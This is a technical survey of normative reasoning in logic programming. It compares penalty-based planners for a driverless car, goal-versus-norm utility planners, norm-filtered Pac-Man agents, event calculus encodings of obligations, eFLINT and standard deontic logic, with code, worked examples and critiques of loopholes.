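An agent can fail to comply in three ways. It can do something that it is not permitted to do, omit something obligatory, or do something that it has a duty not to do. The first three rules below detect these cases, with I for the time step, and the fourth adds the points:

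```
breaks(R, I) :- head(R, neg(permitted(E))), holds(R, I), occurs(E, I).
breaks(R, I) :- head(R, obl(E)), holds(R, I), action(E), not occurs(E, I).
breaks(R, I) :- head(R, obl(neg(E))), holds(R, I), occurs(E, I).
add_penalty(R, P, I) :- breaks(R, I), penalty(R, P).
```

If one action breaks two policy rules, the agent incurs a penalty for each, and the output lists both rules. An earlier system by Harders and Inclezan counted such an action once. In its "risky" mode, that system ignored the policy and looked only for the shortest plan, so it ranked driving at 65 mph no worse than driving at 45 mph.

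The fourth rule needs a `penalty` statement, so if someone forgets to write one for a policy rule, breaking that policy rule adds no penalty. In Tummala and Inclezan's version, the breach then doesn't appear in the output either, because each of their three rules includes the condition on `penalty`.

These obligations have no deadlines, as Tummala and Inclezan acknowledge. An agent incurs a penalty at each time step when it does not comply with a rule that applies. If `ob101` applied throughout the first ten minutes of the class, Ada would incur a penalty for every minute before she arrived, even if she came at 10:07. One solution is to make the rule apply only at minute 10, and only if she has not yet arrived.

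### Emergencies and ordinary trips

The planner also adds up time. A drive between neighbouring locations takes 5 units at more than 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at lower speeds, whatever the length of the road. A stop takes 2. Whoever controls the car states whether there is an emergency, which determines whether time or penalties come first:

```
level(time, 2) :- emergency.      level(points, 1) :- emergency.
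level(time, 1) :- non_emergency.  level(points, 2) :- non_emergency.
:~ level(points, Y), add_penalty(R, P, I). [P@Y, R, I]
:~ level(time, Y), add_time(T, I). [T@Y, I]
```

In one example, the car has to get from location 6 to location 10. There is a "Do not enter" sign at location 8, and at time step 3 a school bus stands between locations 14 and 13. The two modes give these plans:

| Step | Emergency | Penalty | Time | Non-emergency | Time |
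|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 8 at 45 mph | 6 | 10 | 6 to 11 at 15 mph | 15 |
| 1 | 8 to 7 at 85 mph | 3 | 5 | 11 to 12 at 65 mph | 5 |
| 2 | 7 to 9 at 45 mph | 3 | 10 | 12 to 14 at 15 mph | 15 |
| 3 | 9 to 10 at 85 mph | 3 | 5 | Stop for the bus | 2 |
| 4 | | | | 14 to 13 at 25 mph | 15 |
| 5 | | | | 13 to 10 at 15 mph | 15 |
| Total | | 15 | 30 | | 67 |

The non-emergency plan breaks no rule, so its penalty is 0. The emergency plan gets 3 points for passing the sign and 3 for speeding on each of the four roads, for a total of 15. By the figures given, driving 85 mph on every road would take only 20 units for the same penalty, so the program presumably limits speeds on some roads in another way.

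The scale has a flaw in both modes, because the penalty for speeding stops growing at 20 mph over the limit. Between locations 9 and 10, where the limit is 25 mph, the car gets 3 penalty points whether it drives at 45 mph or 85 mph. Once it is 20 mph over, it has no reason not to go 60 over, since the trip is shorter and the penalty is the same.

### What a sum of penalties allows

Adding up penalty points allows several small breaches to outweigh a grave one. On the original scale, driving on while pedestrians cross carries 3 points and failing to stop at a stop sign carries 2. If the only other route has two stop signs that the car could not obey in time, its penalty is 4, so the planner chooses to drive on while the pedestrians cross. In an emergency, saving time takes priority over avoiding penalties. Stopping takes 2 units of time, so the car would not stop for pedestrians.

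Tummala and Inclezan suggest a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, for the rules on pedestrians and school buses. This alone is not enough. In non-emergency mode, seventeen breaches at 3 points each still outweigh it, and in an emergency the size of the penalty makes no difference. So they also add a hard constraint, which removes every plan with a penalty of that size:

```
high_penalty(50).
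:- add_penalty(R, H, I), high_penalty(H).
```

The effect appears in one test scenario, where pedestrians are crossing at location 5 when the car arrives. In emergency mode, the car drives to location 5 at 85 mph, stops, and continues at 45 mph. The earlier system's plan in risky mode has no stop.

If every plan endangers somebody, however, the hard constraint leaves the car without a plan. For dilemmas of this kind, Tummala and Inclezan replace it with a weak constraint at a level above both time and ordinary penalties:

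```
:~ add_penalty(R, H, I), high_penalty(H). [H@3, R, I]
```

This seems the better default because it gives a harmless plan whenever one exists, and otherwise the plan with the fewest grave breaches. The hard constraint is preferable if the operator would rather have no plan than a harmful one, for instance because a person can then take over.

### How long planning takes

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with the earlier system on a laptop, averaging ten runs for each scenario. In the first test domain, the agent has to reach a given room in a set of nine rooms with locked doors, one-way doors, fires and contamination. The second domain is the traffic map.

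| Test | New planner | Improved version | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.15–0.42 s | Not reported | 2.3–3.4 s |
| Traffic, 10 scenarios, six speeds | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| Traffic, 3 scenarios, eleven speeds | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s | 0.6–1.2 s |

In the rooms, both systems found plans of the same length. Tummala and Inclezan think their new planner was faster there because the earlier system computes more complicated measures, such as the percentage of actions that the policy explicitly permits. On the traffic map, the earlier system was faster because it doesn't refine the speeds, so some of its plans include driving at 5 mph where the limit is 25. The new planner went through 3 to 16 rounds of finding a plan and then looking for a better one, compared with 2 to 6 for the earlier system.

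The scenarios with eleven speeds also have more obstacles, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of speeds. A separate test isolates it by running the same ten scenarios with six, seven and eight speeds. The average time over all scenarios and both modes rises from 4.2 seconds to 5.3 and then 9.4. A route of six drives has 46,656 possible combinations with six speeds and about 1.8 million with eleven. The solver doesn't have to try them all, but the search still grows quickly.

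The improved version ignores a policy rule at any step where the rule's action is physically impossible. This also corrects an error in the printed rule about pedestrians, which does not include the car's location, so a car at location 11 would be penalized for not stopping at location 5. But the change also lets an agent escape some obligations by going elsewhere. If Ada takes a train to the coast at 9:00, arriving in room 4 at 10:10 is impossible, so `ob101` would not apply and she would receive no penalty.

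These times are weak evidence of how the planner would perform on real roads. The map has 14 locations and one car, the policy has at most 11 rules, and the program has the pedestrians' crossing times in advance. A car at 25 mph covers more than 30 metres in three seconds, so a planner this slow could choose a route but could not react to someone stepping off the kerb.

### Weighing goals against norms

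The car has a fixed destination, but other agents can also choose which goals to pursue, and may give up one to keep a norm. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, each goal has a value and each norm a cost, and the utility of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total cost of the norms it breaks. The planner returns the plans with the highest utility.

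An earlier paper on this planner, by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*, has an example with an employee. The employee wants a certificate, which requires a test with a fee, and may also go to the office to submit some marking or go on strike. The company can pay the fee, but then the employee must attend a meeting within one time unit or pay a penalty of 4. Nobody can attend the meeting and be on strike. The best plan depends on the values:

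| Goal values | Best plan | Norm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate 8, marking 3, strike 9 | Certificate and strike | Broken | 8 + 9 − 4 = 13 |
| Certificate 5, marking 7, strike 7 | Certificate and marking | Kept | 5 + 7 = 12 |

Both rows have the same norm and penalty, and only the employee's wishes differ. With the first set of values, obeying the norm yields 11, so the penalty would have to be more than 6 to make the employee attend. An employee who values the strike highly enough will break the norm and accept the penalty.

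In the 2017 paper, the agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp 18. Building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks carries a penalty of 5, and failing to stop the water supply within 2 units of detecting poison carries a penalty of 10. Of the three plans compared, one only runs the hospital, for a utility of 25. Another achieves both goals but breaks the shelter norm twice, for a utility of 33. The best plan achieves both goals without breaking a norm, for a utility of 43. This is possible because detecting shocks, evacuating, securing the area and building the shelter take exactly the 13 units available, and the ban on building has expired by the time building starts.

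The example works only because the program omits the formal description's rule that nobody can build a shelter if shocks have been detected. Evacuation requires that same detection, and no action cancels it, so including the rule would make the camp impossible. The poison norm also has a loophole. Only the agent's own detection of poison triggers it, so an agent that never tests the water never acquires the duty to stop supplying it.

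Anyone who reuses the program should check two more details. The line that adds up the goals is:

```
value(TV) :- TV = #sum { V : goal(G,V), satisfied(G) }.
```

Curly brackets denote a set, so if an agent achieves two goals worth 18 each, the program counts 18 in total instead of 36. Replacing the first `V` with `V,G` corrects this. The line for costs has a similar fault and needs the name of the norm added. The program also rejects every plan that achieves no goal. If an agent's only achievable goal is worth 3 and requires a breach that costs 4, the agent will break the norm for a utility of −1, although doing nothing would be better.

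### Who sets the numbers

Tummala and Inclezan want experts in the field and ethicists to set the penalties for the driverless car together. They chose the scale from 1 to 3 themselves, as an illustration. They describe their approach as utilitarian and name the ethics of care as an alternative worth exploring.

Numbers are harder to set in the planner that weighs goals, because goal values and penalties must share a scale. In the earthquake example, the hospital goal is worth 25, more than the penalties for both norms combined, so the agent would break both norms if the hospital goal required it. The agency that makes the norm about poisoned water may not know how highly the rescue team values the hospital, and whoever sets the goal values can undo any penalty by raising them. Ranking by levels avoids this problem, because in non-emergency mode no saving of time can justify even a 1-point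 breach. But somebody then has to decide what counts as an emergency, and an agent that could declare one itself could speed whenever it was late.

Simulation can help policymakers choose penalties. Tummala and Inclezan suggest using planners like theirs to model people who break rules when they benefit from it, and so find weak points in a policy before it takes effect. Such a simulation should reveal faults like the one in the speeding scale, where penalties stop rising at 20 mph over the limit.

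### Pac-Man and learned behaviour

Many agents use reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error to collect rewards, rather than planning with rules. In 2023, Hatschka and colleagues tested whether weak constraints could keep such an agent within norms. Their agent played Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After eating a large pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for extra points. A "vegan" norm forbade eating either ghost, and a "vegetarian" norm forbade eating only the blue one.

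The agent first learned the game over 250 rounds. Then an answer set program served as a filter, ruling out moves that could lead to eating a forbidden ghost. Hatschka and colleagues ran 1,000 games and compared the results with those of an older filter, which used a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic:

| Norm and filter | Games won | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Average time |
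|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, older filter | 90.7% | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan, weak constraints | 91.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian, older filter | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian, weak constraints | 90.6% | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |

Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate about 31 ghosts in 1,000 games with the new filter and 43 with the older one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap for the blue ghost under the vegetarian norm is clearer. Hatschka and colleagues think their agent won fewer of those games because it would rather lose than eat the blue ghost. It still ate some ghosts because the filter considers only one move at a time, so Pac-Man was sometimes already trapped between two edible ghosts with no permitted move left.

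In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) describe a program that plans several moves ahead. It generates sequences of moves, minimises norm violations, and breaks ties by choosing the moves that the agent's training ranks highest. Their example is a gardener who walks across a grid and kills any plant or frog on the cells it enters. Plants stay put, so the planner can avoid them. Frogs move unpredictably, so a plan is safe only if no possible movement of the frogs leads to a death. An ordinary constraint would check only that some movement of the frogs avoids a death, so Adam and Eiter use an encoding that accepts a plan only if every movement does. In general, this kind of planning takes a great deal of computation, so the program looks a fixed number of steps ahead and plans again after each move.

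Using a planner spares an operator from retraining the agent whenever a new norm appears. But Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that the planner needs a model of the environment and handles only norms that apply at every moment, such as "do not kill". They instead train an agent, again in Pac-Man, that loses points whenever its behaviour matches a formula describing a violation. Rewarding compliance can backfire, because an agent can collect such rewards by prolonging the game.

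Neufeld and colleagues also found a problem with ranking norms strictly, as the levels of weak constraints do. In a game with chance events, nearly every move carries some risk of breaking the most important norm. An agent that always puts this norm first will accept any other loss to reduce that risk slightly, so it can end up ignoring the lesser norms and its own goal. Similarly, a driverless car that gave absolute priority to minimizing the risk to pedestrians would never drive. Neufeld and colleagues therefore let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a marginal decline on a more important one. They search for punishments that produce this balance through repeated training runs, but the user still has to define what counts as a good balance.

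## Representing the same norms in the event calculus

A planner has to know which obligations are in force at each step, and Ada has to know which obligations she still has to meet. The rules for checking a log do not derive this directly, because they compare a time constraint with the logged actions and return a verdict. The event calculus is a logic for deriving what holds at a given time from events that start and end states of affairs. It represents an obligation as one of these states. Ada's obligation begins when her class begins and ends when she arrives.

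### Events, fluents and inertia

Kowalski and Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986, in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*. Kowalski says it was mainly intended for database updates and representing discourse. In one of the 1986 examples, an event on 10 May 1970 makes Mary a lecturer, and another on 1 June 1975 makes her a professor. A program can then conclude that she was a lecturer on any date in between, without an entry for that date. The 1986 version also reasoned backwards. From the end of Mary's professorship in October 1980, it could derive that she had been a professor for some period before, even if nobody had entered the promotion yet. Later, simpler versions reason only forwards.

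"Mary is a lecturer" is a fluent, a statement that can be true at one time and false at another. For fluents that are simply true or false, the axioms that Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use come to this:

```
holds_at(F, T)   :- initially(F), time(T), not broken(F, 0, T).
holds_at(F, T)   :- happens(E, T1), initiates(E, F, T1),
                    time(T), T1 < T, not broken(F, T1, T).
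broken(F, T1, T) :- happens(E, T2), terminates(E, F, T2),
                    time(T1), time(T), T1 <= T2, T2 < T.
```

A fluent holds at T if an earlier event initiated it and no event has terminated it since. This default is called inertia. In the same way, a rule in the British Nationality Act program keeps a person a citizen until the program can derive a loss of citizenship. The axioms for inertia are the same for every domain. The programmer adds the log, as `happens` facts, and rules that define which events initiate and terminate which fluents.

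Because of how the axioms compare times, a fluent does not yet hold at the moment an event initiates it, but it still holds at the moment an event terminates it.

### Ada's obligation minute by minute

With times in minutes after midnight, the teacher's norm becomes:

```
time(0..1439).
teacher(ada, c1).   limit(ob101, 10).
happens(begin(c1), 600).
happens(deadline(N, C), T + L + 1) :- happens(begin(C), T), limit(N, L).

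initiates(begin(C), obl(A, arrive(C), ob101), T) :-
    happens(begin(C), T), teacher(A, C).
terminates(arrive(A, C), obl(A, arrive(C), N), T) :-
    happens(arrive(A, C), T), limit(N, _).

happens(viol(A, N, C), T) :-
    happens(deadline(N, C), T), holds_at(obl(A, arrive(C), N), T).
```

The start of the class initiates the obligation, and Ada's arrival terminates it. The last rule derives a violation if the obligation is still in force when the deadline event happens. Here are two runs, one with the fact `happens(arrive(ada, c1), 608)` and one with 614 in place of 608:

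| Minute | Ada arrives at 10:08 | Ada arrives at 10:14 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Class begins, no obligation yet | Class begins, no obligation yet |
| 601–607 | Obligation in force | Obligation in force |
| 608 | In force, Ada arrives | In force |
| 609–610 | No obligation | In force |
| 611 | Deadline event, no violation | Deadline event, violation |
| 612–613 | No obligation | In force |
| 614 | No obligation | In force, Ada arrives |
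| 615 | No obligation | No obligation |

The deadline event happens at 611 because a fluent still holds at the moment it is terminated. If the event happened at 610, a teacher who arrived at exactly 10:10 would still have the obligation at that minute, and the program would wrongly report a violation. *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, by Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, keeps the deadline at its natural time and instead requires, for a violation, that the act is not happening at that moment.

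The result for a teacher who arrives at exactly 10:00 (time 600) depends on another boundary. Since `broken` uses `T1 <= T2`, the arrival cancels the obligation that the class initiates at 600, and the obligation never comes into force. *Formalizing Legislation in the Event Calculus* (Di Bello, 2007) uses a strict comparison instead. The arrival then has no effect, and the program reports a violation at 10:11 even though the teacher was on time.

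The teacher who comes early causes trouble here too, because an arrival at 9:55 terminates an obligation that does not exist yet. The remedy is to record presence as a fluent:

```
initiates(enter(A, V), in(A, V), T)  :- happens(enter(A, V), T).
terminates(leave(A, V), in(A, V), T) :- happens(leave(A, V), T).
```

The rule that initiates the obligation then includes the conditions `venue(C, V)` and `not holds_at(in(A, V), T)`. Entering the room terminates the obligation. A teacher who has been in the room since 8:55 acquires no obligation, but one who looked in at 9:40 and left acquires one.

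In the table, Ada still has to come after she has missed the deadline. If an obligation should lapse at its deadline, as with the wedding cake, one more rule ends it:

```
terminates(deadline(N, C), obl(A, arrive(C), N), T) :-
    happens(deadline(N, C), T), teacher(A, C).
```

This does not hide the violation, because the obligation still holds at minute 611, when the program tests it. The violation is itself an event, so it can initiate something else, such as the duty to hold a replacement class:

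```
initiates(viol(A, ob101, C), obl(A, replace(C), cd1), T) :-
    happens(viol(A, ob101, C), T).
```

### Obligations that begin at once

Hashmi and colleagues object that some obligations begin at the same moment as their trigger, not at the next one. For example, a visitor to a mosque must take off their shoes on entering. Under an Australian telecommunications code, a supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone, and within two working days if it comes by email. An obligation that exists only at the moment of the call cannot be a standard fluent, because a standard fluent does not hold until the moment after the event that initiates it.

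Hashmi and colleagues therefore add a separate predicate for obligations, which brings an obligation into force after a stated delay that can be zero. In the telephone complaint example, the same event starts and ends the obligation, so the obligation is in force for one instant. If the supplier does not acknowledge the complaint at that instant, the program derives a violation.

They also point out that initiating a fluent that already holds has no effect. If one event initiates it at time 10 and another at time 20, it holds from 11, and the second event changes nothing. If Ada is late on Monday and again on Wednesday, and the fluent is just `obl(ada, replace)`, Wednesday's breach adds no new obligation, and one replacement class discharges both duties. The class argument in `replace(C)` prevents this. Hashmi and colleagues instead label each obligation with the time at which it came into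 force. This distinguishes Monday's obligation from Wednesday's, but it would not distinguish the obligations arising from two pizzas that Peter orders from Sue in the same minute.

Their axioms distinguish an achievement obligation, which an agent fulfils by doing something once before the deadline, from a maintenance obligation, which the agent has to satisfy at every moment. Arriving is of the achievement type. A duty to remain in the room until the class ends is of the maintenance type, and here the event calculus is convenient, since both the duty and the teacher's presence are fluents:

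```
happens(viol(A, stay1, C), T) :-
    holds_at(obl(A, be_in(V), stay1, C), T), not holds_at(in(A, V), T).
```

The program derives a violation for each minute that Ada is outside. To get a single violation, the programmer can make the violation terminate the obligation. Hashmi and colleagues make this an option for each norm. They published their axioms without an implementation and sketched a proof of correctness only for obligations that last one instant.

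### Applicability, effect and validity

In the rules so far, `ob101` is always in force. *Time and norms* (Hernandez Marin and Sartor, 1999) extended the event calculus to handle norms that are in force only for a time. According to Akinkunmi and Babalola's summary, it distinguishes the time at which a norm's condition has to hold (applicability), what the norm then requires (effect), and the time during which the norm belongs to the body of rules (validity). The period of validity is called the norm's external time.

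Di Bello, who formalised the Italian citizenship law, gives an example in which the relevant periods differ. A law on social benefits might be valid from 1 January 2007, apply to people who met certain requirements between 1975 and 1980, and produce no benefits before 2020. The last two periods fit inside a rule, as limits on the times in its body and head. Validity concerns the rule as a whole. Di Bello makes it a fluent of the named article, with enactment and repeal as events:

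```
initiates(enact(N), active(N), T)   :- happens(enact(N), T).
terminates(repeal(N), active(N), T) :- happens(repeal(N), T).
```

The rules that start Ada's obligation and derive its violation both get the condition `holds_at(active(ob101), T)`. This gives the same results as the earlier rules about lapsed norms. A repeal at 10:05 prevents the violation, but a repeal at 10:30 leaves it in place, because the program does not test validity again after the deadline event. The `active` fluent also works for a norm that the university repeals and later re-enacts.

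The one-moment delay can still cause mistakes. Suppose a new tax norm comes into force at midnight on 1 January, when the start of the year triggers the duty to pay. The norm becomes active only at the next moment, so nobody owes the tax that year. To avoid this, the enactment event has to come before the trigger.

A chain of conclusions can also rest on a dead article. In Di Bello's example, a person acquires citizenship under article 1 with the approval of the president under article 2 and of the state council under article 3. Checking that article 1 is active is not enough if parliament has repealed article 2. Adding a validity condition wherever a rule uses another article solves this, but then nobody can ask what the law would imply if it were in force, which is useful to a drafter. Di Bello leaves open how to have both. A switch seems sufficient:

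```
ok(N, T) :- holds_at(active(N), T).
ok(N, T) :- simulate, article(N), time(T).
```

Each rule that relies on article N includes `ok(N, T)`. Adding the fact `simulate` turns every validity check off.

### Power, permission and obligation

Artikis and Sergot use the event calculus to specify systems, such as electronic markets, whose members are programs with competing interests and private internal workings. Their specification has four levels: what an agent can physically do, what it has the power to do, what it may or must do, and what happens when it breaks a rule.

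Institutional power is the ability to change someone's legal or official position by performing an act. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give the example of a meeting that closes if the chair bangs the table with a mallet, but not if anyone else does. Power does not imply permission. In an example that Artikis and Sergot take from David Makinson, a priest marries a couple without obtaining the promise the church requires about their children's upbringing. The priest has broken a rule and may face a penalty, but the marriage is valid.

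In the event calculus, power is a condition on the effect of an event:

```
initiates(approve(R, A, C), on_leave(A, C), T) :-
    happens(approve(R, A, C), T), holds_at(pow(R, approve_leave), T).
```

If a colleague without this power "approves" Ada's leave, nothing changes. If the registrar approves it on Tuesday, the leave begins on Tuesday, so it cannot excuse Ada from Monday's class. The version of the leave rule without dates wrongly let a later approval excuse an earlier absence.

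The main example is NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods. A merchant sends a quote, the consumer accepts it, and the consumer then has to send a payment order to a server that also holds the goods. In one run, an agent called ag3 does badly:

| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A merchant offers ag3 a book for 23 | ag3 has the power to accept until time 25 |
| 22 | ag3 accepts, although it cannot afford the price | A contract and an obligation to pay arise, and the program records a breach |
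| 25 | ag3 tries to give up its role as a consumer | No effect, because an agent with an unpaid debt lacks this power |
| 28 | ag3 sends 13 | The obligation remains |
| 32 | A timeout event happens | ag3 loses the role of consumer |

Acceptance at time 22 was forbidden but effective, like the priest's wedding. If ag3 had been able to afford the book but had not paid, the timeout would have suspended it for 10 time units instead of removing it. The timeout also ends the obligation. As the rules are written, only a single payment of at least 23 discharges the obligation, so a second instalment of 10 would not have helped.

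The timeout event specifies the goods but not the buyer. If another agent accepted the same book at time 30, the timeout at 32 would end that agent's obligation after 2 time units and punish the agent for not paying. Artikis and Sergot say that they left out a transaction number for simplicity, and that a full version should add one to every action and fluent. The record of ag3's breach doesn't identify the transaction either, since it contains only the agent and its role. By inertia the record persists until some event ends it, so the program needs a rule that clears it when the consumer pays. Otherwise an agent that accepted a book it could not afford, but eventually paid for it, would get the harsher penalty for a later, unrelated debt.

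### Actions that take time

Akinkunmi and Babalola object to Artikis and Sergot's event calculus because its events are instantaneous. For example, if a robot has to start sweeping no later than 5 minutes after it stops snowing, the event calculus can represent the sweeping only as a start and a stop.

Their sample encoding makes the event calculus look worse than it is. It treats the end of the snowfall as a fluent, although it is an event, and keeps the obligation in force for 5 minutes even if the robot has already begun sweeping. The rules for Ada work for the robot once the names are changed. The end of the snowfall initiates the obligation, the start of the sweeping terminates it, and a deadline event tests whether it still holds.

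Splitting the action loses little. In their own notation, the time constraint for the sweeping norm refers only to the beginning of the sweeping, so a robot that sweeps for ten seconds complies. Their constraints in general compare an endpoint of the action with a point in the situation, and an event calculus log contains both endpoints. It can also express a minimum duration, which their constraints cannot, because they never compare the two ends of one action with each other:

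```
too_short(A, X) :- happens(start(A, X), T1), happens(stop(A, X), T2),
                   T2 - T1 < 20.
```

Artikis and Sergot's version has a further predicate that computes the whole intervals during which a fluent holds.

The rest of the objection concerns only bookkeeping. The argument X, which names one bout of sweeping, is needed to match each stop with its start. If two robots sweep the same yard and the fluent is just `sweeping(yard)`, the fluent ends when one robot stops, although the other is still sweeping. In Akinkunmi and Babalola's notation, every action already has a name.

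### Names for norms

Norms can have an identity in the event calculus. The fluent `obl(ada, arrive(c1), ob101)` contains the name `ob101`, and Di Bello was already putting article numbers into fluents in 2007, as in `cit(X, art1)`. The complaint that norms in the event calculus have no identity does apply to Artikis and Sergot's published program, whose violation record contains neither the rule nor the purchase.

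Because the fluent includes the norm's name, one rule derives violations of every norm about arriving. To add the building rule that gives key holders 15 minutes, the programmer writes `limit(key7, 15)` and a rule that initiates the obligation. If Ada holds the key and arrives at 10:14, her arrival ends two fluents, and the program reports only the breach of `ob101`.

The event calculus still has the drawback of spreading a norm over a rule that starts the obligation, a rule that ends it and a deadline, whereas the five-part head keeps the norm in one place. If the university decides to accept a substitute, the programmer has to change the terminating rule and leave the other two parts alone, and only their shared label marks the three as parts of one norm.

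### Choosing between the two

The event calculus is the better choice for live monitoring. A query at 10:05 for every `obl` fluent that holds lists each agent's outstanding obligations, so "pending" needs no rule of its own. If the log receives events in order, new events cannot change earlier conclusions. Artikis and Sergot chose the event calculus over two other action languages because its logic programming implementation was more efficient for this sort of service.

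However, these axioms can produce too many facts in an answer set solver. With a time point for every minute of a day, one event at noon that ends one fluent produces about half a million `broken` facts, one for each pairing of a time before noon with a time after it. Limiting T1 to minutes at which something happened removes nearly all of them.

The event calculus also handles changing norms well, as long as the changes apply only to the future, because it cannot start or end a fluent in the past. Hashmi and colleagues leave retroactive norms out of their account, and a norm that a court annuls still needs the separate condition `not annulled(N)`.

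Obligations that fall due before their trigger are easier in the five-part notation. Consider the patient who has to fast for 12 hours before a blood test at 7:00. With the appointment entered as a planned situation, one prohibition on eating covers the norm, with the constraint that the meal ends after 19:00 and begins before the test. The event calculus has to derive an event that starts the fast, and the only earlier event available is the booking:

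```
happens(start_fast(P), T - 720) :- happens(book(P, T), _).
```

If the patient books at 20:00, the program starts the fast at 19:00 and classifies a meal at 19:30 as a violation, even though the patient had not yet booked the appointment. The five-part constraint also classifies the meal as a violation. The programmer can correct the event calculus version by starting the fast at the time of the booking if that is later.

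### eFLINT

Programmers who want this style of reasoning without writing the axioms can use eFLINT, a language for norms from the University of Amsterdam that first appeared in 2020. Its programs declare facts, acts and duties, and acts create and terminate facts and duties. In outline, Ada's duty is:

```
Duty must_arrive Holder teacher Claimant registrar
  Related to class, deadline
  Violated when Holds(elapsed(deadline))
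```

The start of the class creates the duty with the deadline 610, and Ada's arrival terminates it. The declaration does not measure time, so the system that runs the program has to add the fact `elapsed(610)`. Without that fact, the program cannot derive that anyone is late.

The language lacked a complete formal definition until Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, translated it into Clingo. "Stable model" is another name for an answer set. Their translation takes inertia from the event calculus but moves one state at a time:

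```
in(F, S+1)      :- in(add(F), S), not in(rem(F), S), state(S+1).
in(add(F), S+1) :- in(add(F), S), not in(rem(F), S), state(S+1).
```

Once something adds F, F holds in the next state and adds itself again, until something removes it.

The translation also corrected an error with negation. In the paper's example, anyone who accesses a dataset has to notify its controllers within 10 time steps, and an administrator controls any dataset that no other user controls. Amy takes control of a set of X-rays, and Bob accesses it at step 9. The old interpreter still counted the administrator as a controller, so Bob would have committed a violation by notifying only Amy. Renaming the type `user` to `agent` changed the result. Under the new semantics, the administrator controls the X-rays exactly when nobody else does.

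An eFLINT program reports two kinds of violation. An act violation occurs in a step between states, when an agent performs an act whose preconditions are not met. A duty violation belongs to a state in which a duty exists and its "violated when" condition holds. If Ada arrives at 10:14, her duty appears as violated in every state from the deadline until she arrives, so counting breaches by state rather than by duty could count hers more than once. After she arrives, only the earlier states contain the duty and its violation.

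A forbidden act still has its effects, as with Makinson's priest. The language also separates physical acts from official ones. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) gives the example of an auction, where raising a hand is a physical act that triggers the official act of placing a bid. A person can always raise a hand, but the bid may be a violation.

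Because the new interpreter runs on an answer set solver, it can search for sequences of events as well as check a given one. Esterhuyse and colleagues suggest searching for cases in which agents do only what is permitted and a duty is nevertheless violated. Taken literally, this search always succeeds for Ada, because staying at home is permitted and violates her duty. To find out whether the caretaker's wet floor leaves her no permitted way to fulfil her duties, the solver has to search for a sequence in which she does only permitted things and violates no duty. If it finds none, the norms conflict.

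In the comparison by van Binsbergen and colleagues, the Clingo version ran faster than the original interpreter in almost all situations. The company Abykys chose this version to govern data sharing transactions. The Clingo version does not yet support physical acts. Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider the language unsuitable for lawyers and intend it as a layer beneath notations that lawyers can read.

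## Comparing the inferences with those of deontic logic

The programs so far derive an obligation only if it is the head of some rule. Deontic logic also has general principles for deriving unstated obligations from stated ones. For example, if Ada must come to class and sign the register, it follows that she must sign the register. A violation report could use that conclusion, but the same principles would also fill the report with nonsensical ones.

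### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic. It has two axioms and one rule, given here as in Hatschka and colleagues but with shorter labels:

```
K    O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
D    O p → not O not-p
NEC  if p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem
```

Under axiom K, q is obligatory if p is obligatory and it is obligatory that p implies q. Axiom D excludes contradictory obligations. The rule NEC makes every logical truth obligatory, such as "Ada comes or Ada does not come". This is odd but harmless, because nobody can violate such an obligation.

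The usual interpretation uses possible worlds. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everybody does what they ought to do, and O p is true if p holds in all of them. D amounts to assuming that this set is never empty. The actual world need not be ideal, so O p does not imply p. The logic can therefore describe a violation as a pair of true formulas, such as O on_time and not-on_time, but the pair does not show which norm the obligation came from.

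Another rule, RM, follows from NEC and K: if p → q is a theorem, then so is O p → O q. NEC turns the theorem p → q into O(p → q), and K turns that into O p → O q. Most of the logic's unwanted conclusions come from RM.

These facts give a program with `obl` terms three test cases:

```
obl(mail, n1).
obl(and(arrive, sign), n2).
obl(enter, ob101).   obl(neg(enter), fl2).
```

Its answer set contains these four facts and nothing else.

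### Ross's letter

The first case comes from the legal philosopher Alf Ross. A clerk ought to mail a letter. "If the clerk mails it, the clerk mails it or burns it" is a theorem, so by RM the clerk ought to mail the letter or burn it. The program does not derive this, because `mail` is only a name inside `obl` and no rule builds longer terms from it. The following rule would, given a list of acts. Its condition `act(X)` stops it from applying to its own conclusions and building ever longer terms:

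```
obl(or(X, Y), N) :- obl(X, N), act(X), act(Y), X != Y.
```

In deontic logic, a clerk who burns the letter still violates O mail, even though the weaker statement O(mail or burn) is also true. But if a program has a rule for deriving O(mail or burn) and treats every derived obligation as a separate duty, a checker would report that the clerk broke one obligation and fulfilled another, and an annual table of fulfilled duties would include the second.

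The weak constraints of Hatschka and colleagues also avoid the unwanted obligation. But their program has two optimal answer sets, and in one the clerk both mails and burns the letter. They remove that answer set with a rule that nobody can do both.

### An obligation to do two things

In the second case, a teacher must arrive and sign the register. "Arrive and sign" implies "sign", so by RM the logic derives a separate obligation for each act. The program derives neither unless the programmer adds rules:

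```
obl(X, N) :- obl(and(X, Y), N).
obl(Y, N) :- obl(and(X, Y), N).
```

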